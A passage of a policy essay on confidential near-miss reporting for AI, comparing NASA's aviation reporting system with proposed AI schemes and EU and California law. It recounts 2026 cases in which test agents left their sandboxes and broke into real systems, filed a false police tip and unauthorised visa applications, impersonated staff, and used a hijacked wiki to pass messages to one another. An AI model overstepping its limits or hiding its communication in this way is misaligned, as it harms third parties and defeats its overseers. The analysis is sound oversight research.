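# Confidential near-miss reporting for AI: who would run it, who would be protected, and whether competitors would share

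## What a near miss is and how AI near misses have come to light

In near-miss reporting, people who work with a hazardous technology report events that could have caused harm but did not, so that others can remove the cause before somebody gets hurt. The best-known example is in aviation, where pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to a body that cannot punish them. Since 2020, researchers and policy groups have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence, and in August 2026 an industry alliance proposed its own scheme. The EU and several US states have passed laws requiring some AI incidents to be reported.

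The subject became pressing in 2026, when developers, government testers and outside researchers disclosed a series of events in which AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer without a person directing each step) acted on real websites and systems that they should have left alone. Some of these events did damage, others nearly did, and a few are hard to classify.

### Terms

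A cracked bracket under a high warehouse shelf is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm although nothing has happened yet. If the bracket gives way and a crate lands in an empty aisle, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the crate breaks a worker's foot, the event is an incident. An engineer who sees the crate's fall in the empty aisle as the first step of a worse accident, the collapse of the whole rack, would call it a precursor event.

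In AI, "incident" also covers cases where a system crosses a limit set for it, whether or not harm follows. The warehouse equivalent is a worker loading a shelf that the manager has closed, even if nothing falls.

Reporting is mandatory if the law requires the employer to tell an inspector about the broken foot, and voluntary if the warehouse can choose whether to report the fallen crate. A report is confidential if a worker tells a safety officer about the crate and the officer agrees not to pass on the worker's name. An unsigned note in a suggestion box is anonymous, so the officer can't go back to the worker and ask which bracket it was, as they could with a confidential report.

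Wei and Heim (2025) compare reporting in nine American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They use similar categories, but they count a near miss as one kind of incident and define both by harm alone. They also note that the field had no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

### The cases of 2026

The July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, set off much of what followed. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents left the test environment, reached the internet and searched for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Record's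 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company published a notice on 16 July and went to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. An alert reached OpenAI's staff on 19 July. They connected it to the breach the next day and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

There had been earlier warning signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and applied fixes, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some of the early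 signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. In one case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

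That first search missed a case from January. Anthropic found it in August and reported it in September, in an assessment that also corrected part of its July explanation. The July report, which made the facts public within a week, had described the events as closer to operational failure than to a fault in the models' conduct. The September assessment concluded that the models had leaned towards treating real systems as simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

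Anthropic's October disclosure came from a wider search. The company first looked for breaches as severe as those of the summer, found none, and then looked for less serious cases, according to a passage of its report that appears in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). In one case, a Claude model on an automated test filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved killings and invented a sighting near the scene. A spam filter caught the message before it reached the unit that vets tips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports, from the police statement, that the model submitted the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. Claude models had also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

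In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public medical statistics reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September. Officials said that the portal holds no individual medical information and that the agent had not compromised the underlying Medicare systems.

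The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, has also had a near miss. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine test. Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

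In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing agents that tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated Epoch staff. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, writes that the agents had an impossible task and were told never to give up. After Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they returned to the live one twice. Nobody was harmed. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, and Trajectory's acknowledges a lapse in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

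The table counts days from the first day of each event. Where an account gives only the month, the count is a range. A dash means these accounts don't give the date. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Event | Detected by developer or tester | Those affected told | Made public | Who revealed it | Days to detection / notice / publication | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
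| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | August | — | September | Anthropic | 182–242 / — / 213–272 | Harm |
| Anthropic, three breaches | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 85–114 / 88–117 / 91–120 (earliest case) | Harm |
| Visa applications | May and August (year of the August ones unsettled) | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic, the press and the State Department | About 4–5 months / 130–160 / 131–161 (May application) | Disputed |
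| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | September | OpenAI to the agency; Australian officials in public | — / 84 / 75–104 | Disputed |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 / 9 / 5 and 10 | Harm |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police and Anthropic | 72 / 81 / 83 | Near miss |
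| AISI test | 25–28 July | — | — | By 5 August | AISI | — / — / 11 at most | Near miss |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | October | — | — | 13 November | Both organisations | — / — / 13–43 | Near miss |

A break-in counts as harm here even if the intruder took little, because the owner must investigate it, replace credentials and repair what the intruder changed. The Medicare case is disputed because the agent reached files that were closed to it, though apparently none about patients.

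### Why the visa applications are hard to classify

According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic had given the model a practice version of an official form to complete. When that version would not open, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the real form. Anthropic's report does not name the agency; the figure of 20 applications comes from the department. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a spokesman said the department processed none of them because all were incomplete. The department also said that nobody had compromised its systems.

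It is also unclear when the applications were submitted. PJ Media puts 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026, while Hoefer writes of "May and August", which suggests a single year. Anthropic told the department more than 400 days after most of the applications were submitted if PJ Media's dates are right, or between 38 and 68 days after if they were all submitted in the same year.

There is a fair case for calling this a near miss, since no consular officer acted on a false application and Anthropic described the October cases as having "minimal real-world impact". But the model went beyond the practice version, which was its limit. The White House called the October cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", which implies that a wrong had already been done. Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident under federal guidance of October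 2026, which reserves the term "control near-miss" for events that fall short of one. One could also argue that a discarded form is neither an incident nor a near miss, but a nuisance of the kind that government websites receive every day.

The disagreement is about whether harm was ever close, which depends on what stopped it. In Philadelphia, a spam filter worked as intended. In the visa case, incomplete forms prevented the harm, but nobody had designed that as a safeguard. A model that had filled in every box might have put false applications in front of an official, and a more capable model is more likely to do so. That seems a good reason to want the case reported, whether or not it counts as a near miss.

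The Philadelphia tip may not have broken an explicit limit. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that the model's instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not expressly bar it from submitting forms. A reporting rule that covered only broken limits would therefore catch the visa applications but might miss an invented witness in a murder case, while a rule that covered only harm would miss both.

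### How the cases surfaced

Most of the measurable delay came before the developer knew that anything had happened. Of the 81 days between the false tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic found the tip. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. The April breach went unnoticed for at least 85 days, and notice followed three days after discovery. A reporting channel can shorten only the time after discovery. Near misses that nobody notices never reach it, so any count of near misses depends heavily on how hard somebody looked. After finding the January case, Anthropic extended its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million. It found no further breach of that severity, but the still broader review that followed uncovered the October cases.

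Outsiders found other incidents. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, went through requests to a public web-scanning service and found agents probing a University of New Mexico digital library and the Data USA website in late May, with no sign that they got in. It later documented failed attempts on the US Department of Education and on Library and Archives Canada. Transluce could not confidently attribute all of this activity to OpenAI, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*. On 1 October a security firm, Asymmetric Security, named 55 more websites after a 48-hour investigation that used only public data, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites*, which adds that Meta and Google have reported similar incidents. The Wikimedia Foundation searched its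 own sites for OpenAI's agents and found unauthorised edits, according to a statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Outsiders can therefore find events that developers have not announced, but they work from public traces and cannot see what an agent was told to do or what a developer's staff knew.

OpenAI has also been working through a backlog of cases. *What Also Happened*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying it has notified "dozens of third parties" on a rolling basis. It started with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, or had otherwise harmed third parties, and it publishes anonymised summaries of them. The post also mentions another escape from a test environment on 20 September.

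### Who was told, what it cost them, and who learned

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public learned of the recent cases through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. These disclosures had no common recipient. Hugging Face went to law enforcement. OpenAI told Hugging Face and notified EU authorities, while Californian officials said that the breach fell below their state's reporting threshold. Anthropic told its evaluation partner and the affected organisations in July, and the White House in October. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published their findings. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately, but did not say what would happen to a company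 that failed to do so. It remains unclear who should be told, and whether a close call should be reported to the same place as a break-in.

Those who did come forward faced criticism and official questions. Anthropic's October report, on cases that by its own account did little damage, drew a rebuke from the police, and the White House used the word "fraudulent". Its July disclosure had already led to questions from Congress. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked for the second time whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner had seen unusual activity before 23 July. Geo News adds that knowingly giving false information to the police is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, although the statute refers to "a person". Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying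 to prevent a repetition. Anyone who reports a near miss takes on some legal risk over an event that might otherwise have stayed unknown, and that risk will affect how much they disclose.

In one case, a developer clearly learned from a rival. OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later, and by the following day Anthropic had found three breaches. It urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Irregular, Anthropic's evaluation partner, has since explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a company name its engineers invented for a test matched a real web domain. Any developer commissioning such tests could check for this mistake. But Anthropic began its review only after a public break-in. OpenAI had earlier internal warnings that might have led other developers to inspect their own test environments before July. These appeared in its technical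 report of 26 August, 92 days after agents first got onto the internet through the internal service.

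## The case for an independent confidential channel on the aviation model

American airlines had a similar problem in 1974, when one airline had a warning that could have helped another but did not share it. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, diverted to Dulles airport because of crosswinds. The crew misunderstood the controller's clearance, descended too early and flew into a ridge in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

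Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered the error only after landing, according to NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a paper on the first 25 years of the reporting system that followed. They reported it to United's new internal reporting programme. The airline warned its own pilots and notified the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). But there was no accepted way to get the warning to other airlines, and TWA's pilots did not know about the near miss. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system, told AOPA that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

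The FAA first tried collecting reports itself. Its programme started on 30 April 1975, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly. AOPA writes that no reports arrived in the first six months. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes misgivings in the aviation community about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself and suggested NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots.

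The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975 that the FAA would pay for the system and grant the immunity, and NASA would run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and Billings, one of its founders at NASA, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter.

The jump from no reports to 1,464 is the best evidence that it matters who receives the reports. The FAA had also offered to waive discipline in 1975, so immunity alone had not been enough. But two other things probably contributed to the increase. Connell recalls that the FAA's deputy administrator insisted on making the incentives "really strong", and an advisory committee drawn from the industry helped develop NASA's version and promoted it to union members.

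### How a report moves through ASRS

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes filing a report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an article of August 2026. He was flying in California when another radio call cut across a controller's message. The controller had told him to remain clear of the busy airspace around a major airport, but he thought he had permission to enter and clipped a corner of it. Nothing happened. He reported it because the same mix of wording and overlapping calls could mislead another pilot in worse conditions. A report like his goes through these steps, which come mainly from NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

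1. The pilot sends in a form, online or by post. A strip at the top holds his name and address, and NASA stamps the date of receipt on it.
2. Two analysts with a background in aviation read the report within five working days. If it concerns a crime or an accident, it leaves the system, and NASA passes it to the investigating agency with the name attached, as the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, explains.
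3. If the report points to a hazard that somebody should deal with, the analysts send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can act on it, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. The analysts choose some reports for fuller study and combine those that describe the same event. One of them may phone the pilot to ask, for example, exactly which words he heard.
5. The analyst takes out anything that would give the pilot away, including company names and aircraft numbers. The airport becomes "ZZZ". NASA (2021) describes this as case-by-case work that requires operational expertise, because the edited report must still be useful for safety.
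6. NASA sends the strip back to the pilot as proof that he filed and deletes its own copy of his details.
7. After a final check the report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original. Instructive reports may also appear in CALLBACK, a monthly newsletter.

Once NASA has returned the identification strip, it has no name to disclose, so the confidential report becomes anonymous. AOPA quotes the programme as saying that it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality in more than a million reports.

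Returning the strip also shows the pilot that somebody read his report. Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. In his time, NASA sent each reporter a thank-you letter, blank forms and the latest issue of CALLBACK with the strip.

The analysts do not investigate reports. Reynard explains that their mandate forbids them to check a report with anyone except the person who sent it. NASA cannot order repairs either, so an alert is a request to someone with the authority to look into the matter.

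### What the reports have changed

ASRS averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although the same issue gives 8,846 for February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the February reports, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, and flight attendants 1,302. Controllers sent 266, and mechanics and dispatchers each sent slightly fewer. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

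Few reports lead directly to a warning. NASA issued 36 alerts in February, about one for every 246 reports. According to AOPA, about 7 per cent of reports reach the online database. NASA still counts the rest in broad categories, and Reynard defends collecting them, arguing that a report that looks trivial by itself can reveal a real problem when combined with others.

The fixes that follow an alert are often small. After one alert about taxiways at Los Angeles airport, a representative promised to repaint and enlarge a faded "X" and move it closer to the runway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and arranged a correction. Pilots also complained of blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert, a problem the FAA's review had not prevented when it approved the plant. ASRS sent out an alert,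 the complaints reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned.

NASA also says that ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight, and that the collision-avoidance system now used on airliners began there. Those claims come from the agency that runs the programme. NASA concedes, as Reynard did three decades ago, that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

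### What the reports cannot measure

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, so the number of reports does not show how often something happens. If 100 events occur in one year and people report 10 per cent of them, ASRS receives 10 reports. If 50 events occur the next year and people report 30 per cent, it receives 15, so reports rise by half even though the number of events has halved.

Rosenkrans (2012) found in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* that a new reporting programme drew far more reports from air traffic controllers than they had submitted before. The better programme is a much more likely explanation than a sudden rise in mistakes. The FAA warns that ASRS data should not generally be used to measure distributions or trends, though it considers them very effective for finding hazards and accident precursors. It also notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft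 dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

NASA tried to measure rates separately by surveying pilots. However, Wood (2009) reports in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that a review concluded nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends in safety.

An AI channel would have the same weakness. A developer that searched its logs thoroughly and reported everything it found would seem more dangerous than one that never searched. Ranking developers by their reports would therefore punish the thorough ones, and developers would soon stop reporting.

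### The proposals for AI

The first proposals were brief. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents, including through collaborative channels. In 2021 Shahar Avin and colleagues went further in *Science*, calling for anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. Both groups wanted developers to report on their own systems. But anonymity would rule out the call-back, one of the more useful steps in the ASRS procedure.

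In 2023 Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, emphasised near misses rather than incidents. Existing catalogues of AI incidents relied on press reports, so they recorded harm that had already happened. He wanted developers, designers and deployers to report how they had prevented a serious incident, through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system like aviation's. Including deployers matters because a hospital or a bank may see a model fail in ways that its developer never tested for.

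*Message Incoming*, a memo by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed to Congress a voluntary national hub, probably at the standards institute NIST. The hub would take reports from companies, researchers, civil society and the public about actual harm and about hazards that could plausibly lead to it, including dangerous capabilities found in a model. The form would ask whether the event arose by itself or from deliberate misuse, and what harm it did or might have done, with as few compulsory questions as possible. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. In return, contributors might see the collected data earlier or in more detail than others. The memo estimates the cost at $10–25 million a year, with bounds taken from the budgets of other government programmes.

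Robusto later made the case again in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The hub he proposes would take reports from developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI systems, on subjects from discrimination and AI-generated intimate images to chemical and biological weapons. He argues that a statute would give people confidence that the hub would last and keep their information secure. He also co-wrote the federation's memo, so the papers should count as two versions of one proposal.

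This hub differs from ASRS in two ways that its supporters tend to overlook. ASRS excludes accidents from its confidentiality, while the hub would collect serious harms and near misses together. Croxton and colleagues also suggest that staff might share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution against organisations that had come forward. Pilots refused to report to the FAA in 1975 because it could punish them. A developer's lawyers would probably have the same worry about a hub that could pass reports to prosecutors, whatever steps its staff took. The hub would be closer to the aviation model if it promised to keep near-miss reports from enforcement agencies and dealt with harmful incidents separately.

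Accascina was responding to the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the industry scheme of August 2026. As a former ASRS reporter, he accepts the comparison with aviation but objects that SAFE has no public, non-commercial body to play the role NASA plays in ASRS. He proposes that reports from developers and deployers stay confidential while the lessons become public. Any exception would have to be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The organisation concerned could correct errors and point out concrete risks in publishing, but would not alone decide whether publication was safe. He wants the lessons open to everyone because people develop AI wherever they have models and computers, and a members-only exchange would leave outsiders to repeat mistakes its members already understood.

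### Does the model carry over?

Other fields have copied ASRS with mixed results. NASA runs a version for American railways, which it says rests on agreements with individual carriers, and it lists health care, firefighting and construction among the professions that have built their own. The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009) calls incident reporting the one lesson medicine took from aviation that "proved to be wrong", and blames an unquestioning embrace of the idea. It accepts that ASRS has been central to aviation's safety record and that medicine gained from most of what it borrowed from aviation, such as checklists and simulator training.

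Reynard argued for ASRS on the grounds that the best way to learn why somebody made a mistake is to ask them. This works less well for AI, because a model often takes the decisive action in a near miss, and its account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as Anthropic conceded in September 2026. The human witnesses are the engineers who configured the test, wrote the instructions or answered the alarm. They may not learn of the event until long afterwards, whereas a pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace usually hears about it within minutes.

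People would still have plenty to report. A log of the agents' actions cannot show why OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test after the alert of 27 June. Perhaps the alert looked like many earlier false ones, or nobody was sure who had the authority to stop the test. Either explanation would be useful to another developer, and it is more likely to emerge through a confidential channel than in a press statement.

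### Hiding the source when there are few developers

De-identification works well in aviation partly because so many people could have written any given report. NASA (2017) lists 618,707 American pilots as of 2012. If each detail left in a published report fits half of the remaining candidates, the number left after *k* details is the starting number divided by 2 to the power *k*.

An airline is the fairest comparison for an AI developer, since both are companies. NASA counted 59 air carriers with internal reporting programmes feeding into ASRS in September 2010. The table compares these carriers with the pilots and an assumed eight frontier developers.

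| Details left in the report | Pilots who fit | Airlines that fit | Frontier developers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 618,707 | 59 | 8 |
| 1 | 309,354 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 154,677 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 77,338 | 7 | 1 |

If each detail in a report rules out half of the remaining candidates, it takes about 19 details to identify a pilot, about six to identify an airline, and only three to identify an AI developer. A report might mention that an outside firm ran the test, that the agent kept a memory between sessions, and that the event took place in the month before a product launch. None of these looks revealing, but a rival could work out the developer's name from all three. Real details rarely divide the field so evenly, and some reveal much more, so anyone who has followed the news may need only one.

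The details that identify a report's source are often the ones that make the report useful. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to determine what a report about a compromised AI agent should contain. A full description of an agent may cover its permissions, memory, tools and their versions, the software it depends on, its connections to other agents and the logs of what it did. The paper focuses on attacks against agents, but suggests that the same description could serve for cases like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The experts also warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A store of confidential reports from every frontier developer would be an obvious target.

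Aviation had a milder form of this problem. According to the FAA, ASRS removed the make and model of the aircraft from its database until 1995 and has kept them since. Many airlines fly the Boeing 737, so naming it in a report does not alone identify the airline, whereas the name of an AI model usually identifies its developer.

Proponents can reply that the public needs the lesson more than the report. The lesson of Irregular's invented company name, for example, is to check that made-up names in a test don't belong to anyone. Publishing that lesson would not reveal where the mistake happened. Accascina's rule allows for this, since the recipient would keep the full report and publish only the lesson. Some of the value would still be lost, because outside researchers could not study the original accounts as they study edited ASRS reports, and would have to trust the recipient to have drawn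 the right conclusion.

Another reply is to widen the group of reporters, as Shrishak, Croxton and colleagues, and Robusto all do. If a deployer reports that a named model deleted a customer's files, the report identifies the developer but not the deployer, who is one of the developer's many customers. Deployers who report would therefore have reasonable anonymity, but a developer reporting on its own unreleased model would still have very little.

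However carefully a report is edited, a developer that reads about its own near miss will recognise it from its logs and may be able to tell which of a few employees wrote the report. An airline can often recognise its own flights too, but a pilot who writes to NASA has at least the FAA's promise of immunity. De-identification protects a source far better from strangers than from an employer, so an AI engineer who reported without permission would need some other protection.

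### Errors that nobody else can see

Justin Philip Flores raised a different objection in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers and military radar operators can see what an aircraft is doing without waiting for the pilot to report it. An AI oversight body that depends on developers to volunteer evidence cannot observe them in this way, so it has little leverage over them. Flores says he is not a pilot, but his point about incentives is a good one.

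A pilot who enters the wrong airspace knows that a controller may have noticed. Filing a report takes a few minutes and protects him from a penalty he might well face otherwise. If the penalty were $1,000 and the report took $20 worth of his time, filing would be worthwhile, even leaving safety aside, whenever the chance of being caught was above 2 per cent. A developer that holds the only logs of a near miss may have almost no chance of being caught, in which case even full immunity is worth almost nothing to it.

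Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a record that developers fill in only when it suits them could be misleading.

A stronger argument for proponents is that pilots report errors that nobody has noticed and that carry no penalty. According to AOPA, about 42 per cent of ASRS reports involve no broken rules. The United crew in 1974 told their company about a mistake they discovered only after landing. Professional concern explains much of this, and there is no obvious reason why AI engineers should have less of it than pilots, although their employers may have more to lose.

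AI near misses are also less private than the objection assumes. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, and Transluce found traces of agents' activity in public records. In several cases in 2026, outsiders would have found the traces even if the developer had kept quiet. But two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice, and an event confined to a developer's own test machines leaves no traces outside. Flores's objection is strongest for these internal near misses, which are also the ones where a warning could arrive before anyone else is affected.

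NASA's paper on the first 25 years of ASRS describes the reports as a complement to mandatory reporting and monitoring, and as a way to fill the gaps left by accident investigations. Controllers, flight recorders and accident investigators establish much of what happened, and ASRS reports add the explanation. A confidential channel for AI would be more convincing alongside some independent record of events, because developers could not then count on unreported incidents staying hidden. Without such a record, the channel could still spread useful lessons among developers who were already willing to talk, but nobody would know how much they had left out.

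## What European and American law already requires to be reported

In aviation, mandatory reports supply part of that independent record. For AI, the EU and California already require reports of certain events, and New York will from January 2027. But almost all of these duties apply only after an AI system has done serious harm, so a developer can have many close calls without having to report any to a regulator.

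Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. They found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

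- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of the obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and the system marks a heart attack as a minor complaint. The event is a serious incident if the patient dies, but not if a nurse spots the mistake and fetches a doctor in time, even though the same fault will still be there for the next patient.

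The word "indirectly" widens the definition a little to cover harm that a doctor causes by relying on the system's wrong answer, but there must still be harm. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) says that monitoring under the Act should, wherever possible, match the framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD also separates incidents, in which harm has happened, from hazards, in which it could have.

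### High-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put these systems on the market under their own name. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened.

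The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that affects people in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

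According to the law firm Freshfields, providers must also investigate without delay under the draft guidance, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Replacing the component involved or changing log files without telling the authority first could break this rule. The Commission expects providers to answer an authority's questions within 24 hours.

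The Act also requires automatic logs, which companies must keep for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify whether the logs must record an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the tasks it hands to other agents. Six months may also be too short, because some breaches are found later than that. Anthropic found its January breach in August, when a company that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted the relevant ones.

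Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain. These requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk are in the same chapter of the Act as these requirements, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system, and nothing to report, before those dates.

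When the duty takes effect, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will instead report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models.

### General-purpose models

The most important duty for frontier developers is in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and which the Omnibus delay does not affect. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement, which is to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The article doesn't specify a number of days.

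The numbers are in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The first report is due within:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Act's own definition does not include cybersecurity breaches, so the Code is slightly broader here. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that developers must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. Developers that sign the Code must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents,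 and give users and other companies a clear way to report them.

The Code mentions near misses only as background to a serious incident. Measure 9.2 requires a serious-incident report to include any patterns from the developer's monitoring that could reasonably be connected with the incident, and gives data on near misses as an example. A developer with 40 close calls would therefore have nothing to file unless a serious incident also occurred, in which case it might have to describe all 40 in its report.

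The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Supplying incomplete information can also lead to a fine. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm Act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether that principle will hold in practice.

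The German wiki case shows how uncertain the duty is when an event does little damage. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the activity. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, and a Commission spokesman later confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. He would not say when the Commission received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

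The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. The wiki's owner could reasonably call the takeover itself harmful, but it falls well short of the serious harm in Article 3(49), and none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The Next Web calls the filing the first serious incident report since the fining power began, but notes that nobody has explained which obligation it came under. OpenAI may not have been required to file it.

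### California's four triggers

California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and it requires them to report a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, gives four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
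2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
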